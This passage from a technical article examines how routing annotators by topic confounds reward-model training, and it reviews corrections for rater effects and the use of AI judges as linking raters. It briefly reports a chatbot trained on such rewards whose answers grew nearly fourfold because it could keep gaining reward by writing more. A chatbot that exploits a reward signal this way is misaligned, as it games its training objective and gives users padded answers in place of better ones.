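| Physics | 0.5 | 73% |
| Cooking | 2 | 98% |
| Either topic, with the true gap | 1 | 88% |

The chatbot improves less in physics because the physics raters were noisy, although better physics answers are worth just as much. Lowering β would help in physics but would also make the chatbot change its cooking answers even more. The company could use a different β for each topic, but it would first have to know that the raters caused the difference.

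Direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the chatbot on comparisons without a separate reward model, has the same problem. It adjusts the chatbot until β times the change in log-odds matches the raters' log-odds, which gives the same 73% and 98%.

The usual accuracy tests won't reveal the shrinkage. Raj proves that multiplying scores by a positive number or adding a constant to them leaves the order of answers unchanged. Halving every physics reward therefore doesn't change how often the reward model picks the better of two physics answers, or which of several it ranks first. Raj notes that policy training also uses the size of the reward, so a reward model can look equally accurate on two topics and still train the chatbot unequally.

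The ranking of the two answers can change if the company adds another term to the reward. Suppose the better physics answer is 300 words longer, and the company subtracts 0.2 points per hundred words to discourage rambling. With the true gap of 1 point, the better answer still scores 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 points higher. With the shrunken gap of 0.5, it scores 0.1 points lower.

Some training methods reduce the problem. The original form of GRPO divides the rewards for each prompt by their standard deviation, which restores the physics rewards to a normal size. But this division also enlarges the reward model's errors, which will be more common in physics. In this example, measuring the physics gap with the same relative precision as the cooking gap would take about seven times as many comparisons.

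Weighting comparisons by stated strength of preference can add to the imbalance. Wang and colleagues trained with a loss that gives a "much better" verdict three times the weight of a "slightly better" one. If one vendor trains its annotators to give strong verdicts, as Wang and colleagues suspect, that vendor's topics count for more in training.

### When a topic's raters like long answers

A reward model receives the prompt as input, but not the rater's identity. If only medical raters judge medical prompts, the model can learn their personal tastes as if they were part of what makes a medical answer good.

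Suppose medical raters favor length by 0.3 per hundred words, although length doesn't affect the quality of an answer. When two answers are equally good but one is 300 words longer, they choose the longer one 71% of the time, and the reward model learns to score it 0.9 higher. With β at 0.5, training raises the longer answer's share from 50% to 86%. The raters would have made the same comparisons if they had no preference for length and every hundred words really made a medical answer 0.3 better. Any split of the 0.3 between the raters' preference and the answers' quality fits the comparisons equally well, because nobody else judged medical prompts.

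Under random assignment, the reward model would still learn the medical raters' length preference, but much more weakly and on every topic. If medical raters made up a tenth of the workforce and the others were indifferent to length, the model would learn a preference of roughly 0.03 per hundred words, including on topics that had no such error under routing.

Having other raters judge medical prompts would not show whose preferences are right. Doctors may prefer longer answers because they recognize a necessary warning that a layperson considers padding. Someone would have to check whether the extra text is correct and useful to find out.

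HelpSteer3 shows that length preferences differ by topic, though it can't provide a real medical example because its annotators were told to skip requests for medical advice. Wang and colleagues measured how much longer the preferred answers were in each part of the data and trained a reward model on each part. They tested the models on RM-Bench, a set of correct and incorrect answers written in several styles. In the table, style helps when the correct answer is longer or more heavily formatted than the incorrect one, and misleads when the reverse is true.

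| Training comparisons | Extra length of preferred answers | Accuracy when style helps | Accuracy when style misleads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilingual | 3.6% | 86.5% | 80.0% |
| General | 8.7% | 90.4% | 67.5% |
| Science | 10.6% | 90.6% | 70.1% |
| Code | 19.4% | 94.0% | 52.2% |

The model trained on code comparisons did little better than guessing when style favored the wrong answer. All four models were scored on the same test, so the differences come from their training data. It is less clear whether they come from the code annotators or from the code itself. The code annotators had instructions to look for comments and good coding style, which tend to make answers longer. They also came from a different mix of countries. About 57% of the general annotators were in the United States and 17% in Britain, while the largest groups of code annotators were in the United States (25%), India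 (20%) and Egypt (15%).

Training a chatbot on these rewards greatly magnified the preference for longer answers. Wang and colleagues trained one copy of a Llama chatbot with a reward model built from the general, science and code comparisons, and another with the multilingual reward model. On the MT-Bench test questions, the original chatbot's answers averaged 1,828 characters, the first copy's 6,920 and the second's 1,830. The annotators had preferred answers that were only 9% to 19% longer, but the chatbot could keep gaining reward by writing more.

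Wang and colleagues suggest that many general annotators were beginners in the subjects they judged and so preferred answers with a lot of explanation. This would be the same kind of rater preference as in the medical example. However, the two copies also trained on different prompts, and the first trained for more than twice as many steps. The first copy scored higher on all three benchmarks, so its longer answers may have been better, but AI judges gave those scores and may also be biased toward length.

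### Two pools on the same pairs

The MultiPref dataset allows a fair comparison of two annotator pools because both judged every pair. According to *ResponseRank* (2025), it has 10,461 pairs of answers, each judged by two ordinary crowdworkers and two experts with a graduate degree in the relevant subject.

*Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) examines the 2,885 pairs on which the two crowdworkers agreed with each other and the two experts agreed with each other. Counting ties as a verdict, the crowdworkers and experts gave different verdicts on 23.6% of these pairs, and they chose opposite winners on 9.2%. Across the whole dataset, the two experts on a pair disagreed 50.1% of the time.

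Rater error alone could produce the 9.2%, even if experts and crowdworkers wanted the same things. If every rater in both pools had an independent 82% chance of picking the better answer, the pools would name opposite winners on about 9% of pairs, leaving ties aside. The six chatbots' win rates are better evidence of a difference. They shifted by −2.1 to +2.8 percentage points when Jha switched pools, whereas chance would typically shift them by about one point, given about 3,500 comparisons per chatbot. The pools therefore probably differ somewhat, although the rule for settling split votes may have contributed to the shifts.

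The six chatbots ranked in the same order with either pool. Jha warns that this offers little reassurance about reward models, which learn from individual pairs instead of averages. That is a conjecture, since Jha did not train a reward model on either pool's labels. Such an experiment would be easy to run on MultiPref.

### Routing to AI and to specialists

*Hybrid Preferences* (Miranda et al., 2024), which introduced MultiPref, studies how to route each instance to either human or AI feedback. Jha quotes its assumption that annotators within a group do not vary, which is hard to reconcile with experts who disagree half the time.

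This kind of router can create the first confound even if the AI is no more accurate than people. An AI judge that gives the same verdict on every similar pair looks very consistent, even if the verdict is wrong. If the router sends clear-cut topics to the AI and contested ones to people, the reward model will learn larger reward gaps on the AI's topics, partly because those topics are clearer and partly because the AI's verdicts vary less.

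Companies have also been replacing general raters with specialists. xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, cut at least 500 annotation jobs before a planned tenfold increase in specialists (Reuters, *xAI Lays Off Hundreds of Generalist AI Tutors*, 2025). Entrepreneur's *Elon Musk’s Startup xAI Is Laying Off 500 Employees* reports that the cuts removed a third of a team of 1,500, while xAI kept hiring in fields such as medicine and finance. The increase may have fallen short of the plan, since xAI paused specialist hiring the following year (Miller, *xAI Freezes Specialist Hiring for Grok Chatbot Amid Regulatory Pressure*, 2026).

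Mercor supplies professionals to AI developers, and its customers have included OpenAI and Anthropic. The Chinese news report *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (凤凰网, 2026) cites the company's claim that about 30,000 of these professionals work on its platform each week. Much of their work is writing detailed criteria for a good answer rather than comparing two answers. The medical example applies here too. If only doctors write the criteria for medical prompts and ask for thorough answers, the chatbot will learn to be thorough in medicine, but the criteria alone won't show whether patients benefit.

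### Which datasets identify their raters

To look for either confound, an analyst has to know which comparisons came from the same person. Only some public datasets release this information.

*RE-PO* (2025) reports that MultiPref has identifiers for 227 annotators. Jha also used the human votes from MT-Bench, which label each voter as one of the benchmark's authors or as a recruited expert. PRISM, a collection of conversations between 1,500 people and various chatbots, has stable identifiers too. HelpSteer2 has no annotator identifiers. NVIDIA's *HelpSteer 3* page lists up to three individual scores per pair, each with a written reason, but no field for the annotator.

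| Dataset | Who judged each item | Rater identifiers | Can it show how raters differ on the same items? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | Two crowdworkers and two experts | Yes | Yes |
| MT-Bench votes | Authors and experts, with 292 comparisons judged by both | Yes | Yes, for the shared comparisons |
| PRISM | The person who had the conversation | Yes | No |
| HelpSteer2 | Three to five annotators | No | Only that some disagreed |
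| HelpSteer3 | Three to five annotators from the topic's pool | No | Only that some disagreed |

PRISM shows that annotator identifiers alone are not enough to separate annotator effects from item effects. Each participant judged only their own conversations, so no two people judged the same item and the data are disconnected. Raj compares participants by measuring how much each person's scores rise with those of a shared reward model. This assumes the reward model is equally accurate on everyone's conversations. If it is poor at judging poetry, someone who mostly asks for poems will seem to respond weakly to quality.

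HelpSteer3 has the opposite gap. It includes several judgments of each pair but no way to link judgments made by the same person. From the released data, an analyst can't tell whether any of the 6,400 annotators worked on more than one topic, or whether the people who preferred long code answers also preferred long answers on other topics.

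## Correcting reward-model training data

Developers train reward models on both comparisons and ratings. A rater's severity cancels out of a comparison but not out of a rating. Ratings are simpler to correct because the many-facet Rasch model already includes a term for severity.

### Adjusting ratings of summaries

*Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation* (Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish, 2026) applied the many-facet Rasch model to human ratings that OpenAI released from its early work on training language models to summarize text. In these data, 15 trained raters gave 6,312 ratings to 639 summaries of news articles, though the paper also gives 639 as the number of articles. Raters used a seven-point scale for coherence, factual accuracy, coverage and overall quality. The summaries came from 19 systems. Most were language models trained in different ways, one was a set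 of human-written reference summaries, and one copied the first three sentences of each article.

At least two people had rated 371 of the summaries. Their weighted kappa, a measure of agreement that penalizes large disagreements more than small ones, was 0.50 for accuracy, 0.48 for coverage, 0.47 for overall quality and 0.31 for coherence. These figures are low partly because most raters gave so many 7s that they would often agree by chance. On accuracy, the two scores were identical 68.5% of the time.

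Raters 02, 06 and 08 were consistently lenient, and Raters 04, 10 and 12 were mostly severe. Rater 10 also kept to the middle of the scale. T5, which had been trained on summaries of the same kind of news article, was the best language model on raw averages. A model trained with human feedback came third. After adjustment for the raters, that model and a smaller one, also trained with human feedback, ranked above T5 and the human-written summaries. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish conclude that some systems looked good only because lenient raters had scored them.

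### Whether the adjusted scores share a scale

That conclusion holds only if the adjusted scores of all 19 systems are on one scale, and they may not be. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish fitted a separate model to each system's ratings. They also tried a joint model with a term for each system but could not estimate it.

Each separate fit needs its own zero point, usually the average severity of its raters. Suppose systems X and Y are equally good, with a true location of 1 logit, but X's raters are 0.5 logits more severe than the whole panel and Y's are 0.5 logits more lenient. Each fit treats its own raters as average, so X gets an adjusted score of 0.5 and Y gets 1.5. The adjustment makes X's summaries comparable with one another but removes none of the error from the comparison between X and Y. Another common convention sets the average summary to zero. All systems would then have about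 the same average, and their ranking would be mostly noise. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish don't report which convention they used.

The zero points would match if the same raters had scored every system in the same proportions. This may be nearly true, since most raters scored all 19 summaries of each article they worked on. But in that case a lenient rater would have raised every system's raw average by about the same amount, so leniency could not explain why the ranking changed.

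Something other than severity probably contributed. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish also fitted an IRT model with no rater terms, and it had already moved the larger human-feedback model from third to second. That change came from converting ratings to logits, which stretches differences near the top of the scale. Noise may also have contributed, because dividing 6,312 ratings among 15 raters and 19 systems leaves about 22 for each combination, most of them high, and each fit estimates a severity and six thresholds for every rater. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish call the work a proof of concept.

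A joint model may still be possible. The earlier one may have failed because each summary belongs to one system, so raising a system's term and lowering the locations of all its summaries by the same amount changes no prediction. An analyst could leave out the system terms, fit all the summaries together with one severity per rater, and then average the summaries' locations by system. Raters who scored several systems would link those systems. OpenAI's data are public, so this would be easy to try.

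### Adding rater terms to the loss

For comparisons, the rater habits that matter are consistency, position bias and taste. The previous section's formula for them can go straight into the reward model's training, with a separate consistency c, position bias b and taste for length t for each rater:

loss = −sum of ln(probability the formula gives to each actual choice) + penalty for extreme values of c, b and t

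The developer trains these rater terms together with the reward model, then discards them and uses only the scores. If one rater likes long answers more than the others do, her t can account for that preference, so the scores don't have to reflect it.

Like severities, the terms need a reference point, such as an average c of 1 and an average t of 0. The correction therefore removes differences between raters, but a taste they all share stays in the reward.

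Several published models are versions of this loss. Chen, Bennett and colleagues (2013), in *Pairwise Ranking Aggregation in a Crowdsourced Setting*, introduced Crowd-BT, which ranks items while learning how good each annotator is. If p is the Bradley–Terry probability of preferring answer A, the probability that a rater reports preferring A is

q × p + (1 − q) × (1 − p)

A rater with a q of 1 follows the scores, one with a q of 0.5 answers at random, and one with a q of 0 reports the reverse. *Aggregation of pairwise comparisons with reduction of biases* (2019) models raters who sometimes follow the scores and otherwise react to irrelevant features of the task, such as where an item appears on the screen. Other models use the multiplier c, which *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) treats as the annotator's commitment, from 1 for full commitment to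 0 for random labeling.

Adding rater terms has produced only small gains on real data. Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) compared eight methods on two datasets in *Finding the Signal in the Spam*. In the first dataset, 4,091 workers made 250,249 judgments about which of two faces was older. The ordinary Bradley–Terry model ordered 79.01% of pairs correctly, and the best model with rater terms ordered 79.21% correctly. The second dataset had 11,763 judgments about which of two passages was harder to read, and accuracy rose from 68.04% to 70.02% with Crowd-BT.

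The organizers of the face dataset had already removed workers who failed easy test questions, so there was little left to correct. When Shejole and colleagues added simulated spammers, up to 44% of the workforce, the ordinary model's performance fell sharply, while models with consistency terms held up much better. Consistency terms therefore mainly protect against bad raters. In simulations without hostile raters, they helped when comparisons were plentiful, but models that used them lost some accuracy when comparisons were scarce.

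Both datasets come from ordinary crowdsourcing, and the theory assumes nearly random assignment. Shejole and colleagues' convergence proof requires the worker and the two items in each comparison to be independent random draws. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) likewise assumes a randomly chosen annotator for each query, and a router violates both assumptions.

### Judging raters by the model's own predictions

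*RE-PO* applies Crowd-BT's idea to training a chatbot directly on comparisons. It uses the chatbot's current predictions and each rater's reliability to estimate the chance that each label is correct. It then sets each rater's reliability to the average of these chances over that rater's labels, trains the chatbot with each label weighted by its chance of being correct, and repeats.

On MultiPref, which includes rater identifiers, the method raised a Llama model's win rate on an automated benchmark from 39.3% with ordinary DPO to 44.4%, and a Mistral model's from 26.4% to 28.8%. It brought similar gains, of 3.3 and 4.4 points, on datasets without rater identifiers, where it treated all labels as coming from one rater. Much of the benefit may therefore come from discounting suspicious labels rather than from knowing who gave them.

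Routing can make this method underrate specialists. Suppose a specialist is always right. The chatbot gives her choice a 90% chance on 70% of her pairs, but it is mistaken about the other 30% and gives her choice only a 10% chance. If the chatbot's predictions stayed fixed, her estimated reliability would settle at 75%. On the pairs that the chatbot gets wrong, the chance that her label is correct would then come out as

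0.1 × 0.75 ÷ (0.1 × 0.75 + 0.9 × 0.25) = 25%

The annotator would have the least influence on the pairs where the chatbot most needs correcting. As training continues, the chatbot's predictions may come to agree with her labels, but the method does not guarantee this. *RE-PO* proves that the reliabilities are recoverable only for a chatbot whose predictions already match true preferences, and it warns that a badly misaligned starting model could cause the method to fail. A router that sends specialists the prompts on which the chatbot does worst makes that failure more likely.

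### The overlap each method needs

*Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* gives conditions under which an analyst can recover a multiplier for each rater. Comparisons must link all the items to one another, and shared pairs must link all the raters. The two items in each shared pair must also differ in score, since a pair of equally good answers can't show who is more consistent. The scores are then unique up to an added constant and a multiplier that may be negative.

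In the paper's experiments, however, the simulated raters never judged the same pair. The paper states that its proof does not cover this case, but the method still found the right direction in about 99% of synthetic runs in which reliable raters outnumbered adversarial ones. One reward function scored every item, so what it learned from one rater's pairs also applied to another's. This worked because all the raters received random pairs of the same kind. If one rater had judged only medical answers and another only poems, the reward function could have learned different rules for the two topics, leaving no basis for comparing the raters.

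| Method | What it estimates for each rater | Overlap it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Many-facet Rasch model | Severity, thresholds | Shared items linking all raters, with every system in one fit |
| Crowd-BT | Chance of following the scores | Raters who judge the same pairs, or at least the same kinds of pair |
| RE-PO | Chance that a label is correct | The same, or a chatbot that already predicts true preferences |
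| Consistency multiplier | Consistency | Shared pairs whose answers differ in quality |
| Taste terms | Preference for length or another feature | Raters from different pools judging the same kinds of pair, with answers that differ in that feature |

If consistency or taste changes from topic to topic, each topic needs its own overlap.

### When identity and topic coincide

When only medical raters judge medical prompts, as in the previous section's example, adding rater identities to the loss doesn't remove the confounding. The model fits the comparisons equally well however the raters' preference for longer responses is divided between the reward and their t terms. An analyst also can't separate the size of the medical score gaps from the raters' consistency. If several medical raters judge the same pairs, the analyst can estimate how they differ from one another, but not what they have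 in common.

Training will still produce an answer, but the penalty and the reward model's design determine what it is. A strong penalty on the taste term t leaves nearly all of the annotators' taste in the reward, as it would be without any correction.

*Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) reports the closest experiment to this situation. It used a public dataset with two halves. In one half, people judged answers to ordinary requests for helpfulness. In the other, people tried to provoke harmful answers and judged them for harmlessness. Each type of prompt therefore had its own standard of judgment, just as each topic has its own pool of raters under topic routing. Other researchers had already added synthetic labels for each pair based on the opposite standard. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar mixed some of these into training sets of 30,000 comparisons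 and gave each reward model the standard used for every label.

They tried three designs. The simplest took the standard as an extra input, and another had a separate output for each standard. The most elaborate also had a second network that predicted the standard from the reward model's internal representation of the answer. They trained the reward model to make these predictions fail, so that it would rely less on the type of prompt. The table shows how often each design predicted the right choice on new pairs judged by the opposite standard.

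| Training pairs judged by the opposite standard | Extra input | Separate outputs | Separate outputs and second network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 54.9% | 53.8% | 53.5% |
| 10% | 55.9% | 56.3% | 58.9% |
| 20% | 56.7% | 58.6% | 61.3% |
| 50% | 60.0% | 62.9% | 63.7% |

With no overlap, all three designs did little better than guessing, and the most elaborate did worst. With 10% overlap, the most elaborate design recovered about half of the lost accuracy, while the simplest recovered a fifth. A better design can therefore make good use of a little overlap, but it still needs some. This is encouraging for the randomized exceptions described earlier, which would create that overlap.

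The result may not apply exactly to pools of raters. The labels for the opposite standard were synthetic, and helpfulness and harmlessness conflict more than the judgments of doctors and laypeople usually would. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar also gave the models the standard behind each label, which a company would not know if it had not recorded how its raters' aims differed.

### Mixtures of reward models

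Some methods are designed to accommodate varied preferences without using rater identities. In *PrefMoE*, Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model with four specialized parts and a gate that weights each part's contribution to an item's score. The items were clips of simulated robots, and people chose the better clip in each pair.

Yuan and colleagues trained reward models on labels from 10, 25, 50 or 100 annotators, keeping the total number of comparisons the same. They then used each reward model to train a robot controller. Controllers trained with a single-part reward model got clearly worse as the number of annotators grew, while those trained with a four-part model hardly changed. The two designs were about equal with 10 annotators, but with 100 the four-part model scored 84.3 on the benchmark's scale and the single-part model scored 77.4.

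This result shows that labels from a large pool of annotators can be harder for one reward model to fit, and that a mixture can help. It doesn't show that the mixture separates annotator effects from item effects, because the gate receives the clip but not the annotator's identity, and so makes the same prediction for two annotators who disagree about the same pair. The four-part model is also larger, which may explain some of its lead.

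Yuan and colleagues did not test routing, and routing might make the gate a disadvantage. A gate can detect a medical prompt and assign it to one part of the model. If only medical raters judged such prompts, that part would fit those raters' preferences more closely than a single shared model would.

### A procedure for routed comparisons

A company with routed comparisons could combine these pieces as follows.

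1. Log the routing. Store the rater's identifier and pool with every comparison, along with the order of the answers, the router's score and the probability that each pool would receive the pair. Keep all the individual votes, including those that a later filter removes.

2. Check connectedness separately for each type of item. Count the medical pairs that both medical and other raters judged, and do the same for every other topic. If a topic has none, collect some before fitting anything. The answers in these pairs should differ in quality, length and any other feature that the correction will cover.

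3. Fit the scores and the rater terms together. Choose a few taste features in advance, because a very flexible taste term could absorb real differences in quality. Start all the scores at zero and give all raters the same positive consistency. In simulations with three reliable raters and one adversarial one, *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* reports that this start found the right direction in all 200 runs, while large random starting scores did so in only 36%.

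4. Report a sensitivity range for whatever the overlap can't settle.

5. Retrain the reward model at both ends of the range, discard the rater terms, and train a copy of the chatbot with each version. If the chatbots answer alike, the remaining uncertainty doesn't matter much.

6. Test on a full crossed panel. Draw new pairs at random from every topic and have every member of the panel, including people from each pool, judge all of them.

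Step 2 allows a check on taste for length that needs no reward model. The check uses the shared pairs on which a medical rater and another rater disagree. If the two are equally consistent and have the same position bias, the quality of the answers cancels, just as an essay's location did for examiners A and B. The log-odds that the medical rater, rather than the other rater, chose the longer answer then equal the difference in taste times the difference in length. For example, if the medical rater chose the longer answer in 71 of 100 disagreements on pairs whose answers differ by 300 words, the difference in taste is ln(71 ÷ 29) ÷ 3, or 0.30 per hundred words, with a standard error of 0.07.

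If no medical pairs are shared, step 4 must cover the whole range of plausible tastes. The table continues the medical example, with β at 0.5 and a choice between two equally good answers, one 300 words longer than the other.

| Assumed taste of medical raters (per hundred words) | Extra reward for the longer answer | Chatbot gives the longer answer after training |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9 | 86% |
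| 0.1 | 0.6 | 77% |
| 0.2 | 0.3 | 65% |
| 0.3 | 0 | 50% |

All four rows fit the comparisons equally well. If the company can't accept both 50% and 86%, it needs other raters on some medical prompts.

The crossed panel in step 6 is expensive, but ordinary test data can't replace it. Held-out comparisons come through the same router, so a reward model that has learned the medical raters' tastes will score well on them. In Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's experiment, the models trained with no overlap were right on 64% to 68% of new pairs judged by the usual standard, so a conventional test would have shown nothing wrong. The panel also needs many pairs. If the corrected and uncorrected reward models disagree on 10% of pairs and the corrected one is right on 60% of those, its accuracy is two points higher, and the company needs about 1,000 pairs to distinguish that gain from chance.

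No published experiment appears to have tested this procedure, or any correction for rater differences, on human preference data in which a router assigned items to raters. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar used synthetic labels for the missing judgments. *RE-PO* used real raters, but both rater pools in its MultiPref data judged every pair. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* used simulated raters.

MultiPref would be a good dataset for testing corrections at no extra labeling cost. Researchers could imitate a router by keeping only the experts' labels on some subjects and only the crowdworkers' labels on the rest. They could then restore 0%, 5% or 10% of the hidden labels, apply a correction, and measure how well the reward model predicts the remaining hidden labels.

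### Values and expertise

A rater who differs from the others may know more than they do or want something else from a chatbot. On this view, "correcting" her means throwing away expertise or overruling a legitimate preference. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give the example of medical experts, whose work leads them to ask about niche topics and prefer detailed answers full of jargon. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) allows each annotator to have their own reward function, but notes that most of the methods it surveys take only the pairwise choices as input.

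That is a serious problem for methods that describe each rater with a single reliability. In one set of simulations in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, three reliable raters received an average trust of about 0.84 and an adversarial rater about −0.84. Training then counts the adversary's votes in reverse, which is useful against sabotage. But if three raters sincerely prefer long answers and a fourth sincerely prefers short ones, the fourth rater's labels look just like a saboteur's on pairs that differ mainly in length. The method would then count her votes for short answers as evidence for long ones.

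Taste terms avoid this by attributing her choices to a preference about length, so her judgments of accuracy or clarity keep their full weight. They also let the developer decide whose preference the reward should reflect. Suppose shared medical pairs show that doctors favor length by 0.3 per hundred words more than other raters do. If the developer sets the doctors' taste term to zero, the reward follows the doctors' standard and includes the extra 0.3. If the developer sets the other raters' term to zero instead, the reward follows their standard and is lower by 0.3 per hundred words. Weighting the two pools equally puts the reward halfway between. All three options fit the comparisons equally well, so the developer has to choose on other grounds, such as whether the extra text contains warnings that patients need.

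The developer can also keep the rater terms and train different rewards for different users. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar point out that a chatbot trained on average preferences may serve some groups poorly.

If raters differ for legitimate reasons, respecting those differences requires separating the effects of raters from those of items. But if only doctors have judged medical prompts, the data contain no other standard to choose. Using such comparisons uncorrected isn't neutral either, because each topic then follows the standard of whichever raters the router happened to send it to.

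## AI judges as raters of every item

Having human panels label the same items is expensive, and an AI judge, a language model that rates items by following a prompt, looks like a cheap substitute. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, made more than 110,000 calls to twelve judges for about $460. At that price, a team can have a judge label every item in a project. Two panels with no items in common would then each share items with the same judge.

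### What the link assumes

Suppose generalists label only answers to easy prompts, specialists label only answers to hard prompts, and the judge labels all of them. Call the severities of the two panels g and s, and the judge's severity j(easy) on easy answers and j(hard) on hard ones. An answer's location cancels when two raters label it, so the easy answers give an estimate of g − j(easy) and the hard answers give an estimate of s − j(hard). Subtracting one from the other gives the estimated gap between the panels:

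[s − j(hard)] − [g − j(easy)] = (s − g) − [j(hard) − j(easy)]

The estimate equals s − g, the quantity the analyst wants, only if the judge is equally severe on easy and hard answers. A judge that is equally harsh on every answer doesn't bias the estimate, because its overall severity cancels.

In the table, specialists are truly 0.5 logits more severe than generalists, and the judge is exactly as severe as the generalists on easy answers.

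| Judge's extra severity on hard answers | Generalists' severity relative to the judge | Specialists' severity relative to the judge | Estimated gap between panels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −0.5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

A judge that is 0.5 logits harsher on hard answers makes the gap disappear, and the analyst then places every hard answer 0.5 logits too low. If generalists would pass a hard answer half the time, the model predicts a pass rate of 38%.

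Labeling more items doesn't remove this bias, just as it wouldn't for a human rater whose severity changes with the kind of item. A connectivity check wouldn't detect it either, because the judge shares items with every annotator.

### Severity by topic

Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, had nine language models answer the ten questions of the Measuring Hate Speech corpus. They fixed the comments' scores and the questions' difficulties at the values estimated from human ratings, then estimated each model's severity on that scale. On 70 comments with more than 200 human annotations each, all nine models called comments hateful more readily than the median human. The models' severities ranged from −0.18 logits for GPT-5.4 to −1.27 for Llama 3.3 70B. A model's severity would not harm a link if it were the same for every comment.

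To test whether each model's severity was the same across groups, Sachdeva and Boudol used 5,990 comments about 14 groups of people and added an interaction for each combination of model and group. Of the 126 interactions, 82 were statistically significant. Chance would produce only about 13 at the 10% significance level, the loosest they marked. All nine models had a lower threshold for calling comments about Muslims hateful than their overall severity predicted, and they generally had a higher one for comments about gay people. With thousands of comments, even small shifts can be significant, so the count shows that shifts are common but doesn't show how large they are.

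A company might send comments about Muslims to one panel and comments about gay people to another, then link the panels through one of these models. The panel that rated comments about Muslims would then look too reluctant to call things hateful.

The models also differed from people on particular questions, and 30 of 90 interactions were significant. The models took the most severe questions more literally than people did. For one comment about violence against disabled people, 75% of humans but 11% of the models saw a call for genocide. These differences matter less for a link as long as every comment is rated on all ten questions.

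A correlation would not have shown any of this, because the separate scale that Sachdeva and Boudol built from the models' ratings alone ranked the comments much as the human scale did, with a correlation of 0.916.

### Severity by quality

Sunkavalli's preregistered audit comes closest to testing the condition for a router that sends poor work to senior raters. Twelve judges each marked 977 Portuguese practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national school-leaving exam, three times on a scale of 0 to 1,000. The most lenient judge averaged 30 points above the human marks and the most severe averaged 189 below, a spread of 219 points. Yet all twelve judges' correlations with the human marks were between 0.47 and 0.56.

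The judges averaged 62 points above the human mark on the weakest fifth of essays and 216 points below it on the strongest fifth. Part of this pattern is regression to the mean, because an essay that a human marked too low by chance will usually get a higher mark from any second rater.

Sunkavalli therefore repeated the test on English essays that two trained people had marked independently, sorting the essays by one person's marks and comparing the judges' marks with the other's. In two of the four essay sets, all 11 remaining judges were still harsher on better essays. The median difference was 0.72 points on a scale with a range of 5 and 3.28 points on one with a range of 12. The third set showed no such pattern. In the fourth, a set of long narratives, the judges were more lenient on better essays.

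A link through these judges would be biased in different directions for different essay sets. If a judge is too lenient on poor work and specialists receive that work, the specialists look too severe. For example, if hard answers are truly 10 points worse than easy ones but the judge marks them only 3 points lower, the other 7 points appear as severity on the specialists' part.

The way a judge scores can have a similar effect. In *AI Rater Discrimination Depends on Scoring Protocol in Complex Clinical Decision-Making*, Baek, Hur and Kim (2026) had four open-source models rate AI-written treatment recommendations for 16 synthetic diabetes patients. Without a rubric, the average score on every question fell between 74 and 78 out of 100. With a rubric written for each patient, the averages ranged from 27 to 66. The score gap between recommendations written with reference documents and those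 written without them was 1.8 to 5.1 times as large with the rubrics. A larger gap isn't necessarily more accurate, and the rubric scores were calculated differently. But if a judge gives nearly every item about 75, an analysis that relies on its scores will attribute much of any difference between two sets of items to the people who labeled them.

### Severity by version and prompt

A judge can also change during a project. Sunkavalli compared five pairs of older and newer models and found a significant shift in severity, of 19 to 133 points, in every pair. Claude Sonnet 4.6 marked the same essays 133 points lower than Sonnet 4.5. If a team used Sonnet 4.5 for the easy items and 4.6 for the hard ones, the estimated gap between the panels would include the whole shift.

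Re-marking 20 essays with both versions would have detected four of the five shifts at least 86% of the time, and detecting the smallest would have taken about 100 essays. Re-marking isn't always possible, though. One of the twelve judges became unavailable halfway through the study. It is safer to have one version label everything in a single run, with easy and hard items mixed together.

The prompt also needs to stay the same. When Sachdeva and Boudol reversed the order of the questions, four of their nine models became significantly more severe. The shifts ranged from 0.27 to 0.61 logits, about the size of the bias in the example above.

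Asking a judge for several sub-scores in one call creates another problem, halo, in which an overall impression pulls the sub-scores together. Sunkavalli's preregistered comparison suggested that judges had more halo than trained people, but it compared judges on one exam with people on another. When judges and two people scored the same essays on the same traits, no judge had more halo than the person with the most. Scoring each trait in a separate call cut the median halo from 0.31 to 0.16 in a group of cheaper judges. Five sub-scores with a lot of halo contain less information than five independent labels, so a link that treats them as independent will understate the standard error.

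### Items that are hard for people and items that are hard for AI

People and AI judges may struggle with different items, although "hard" has so far meant hard for the prompt's readers in general. In *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026) studied 1,600 news summaries, each rated on four criteria. They fitted one many-facet Rasch model to the ratings of eight people and another to those of 17 open-weight language models. For each summary and criterion, they averaged the absolute differences between the ratings and the Rasch model's predictions. They call the result "residual hardness". It is high when ratings remain erratic after the Rasch model accounts for the summary's quality and the raters' severity.

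Human and AI measures correlated at 0.37 for quality but only 0.145 for hardness. Noise must explain some of this weakness, because each human figure averages only eight ratings. The AI judges were also small, with at most 14 billion parameters. But limiting the comparison to the three human experts and the seven largest models raised the rank correlation for quality to 0.69 and left the one for hardness at 0.09.

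The differences between criteria are too large to be noise. Cong and colleagues called a rating task hard if its hardness was above the median for that group of raters.

| Criterion | Hard for people | Hard for AI judges |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency (the article supports the summary's claims) | 50.8% | 74.7% |
| Coherence (the summary is well organized) | 57.3% | 34.8% |
| Relevance | 43.0% | 41.6% |
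| Fluency | 48.9% | 48.9% |

This is only indirect evidence about the link, because residual hardness rises both when judges' errors scatter and when they all err in the same direction, and only a shared or consistent error biases the estimated gap. The study is more directly relevant to routing. A router that relies on difficulty estimates from AI judges will send people many factual checks that people find no harder than other items, and will keep for the AI judges many coherence ratings on which people disagree.

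### When the judge's uncertainty is the router

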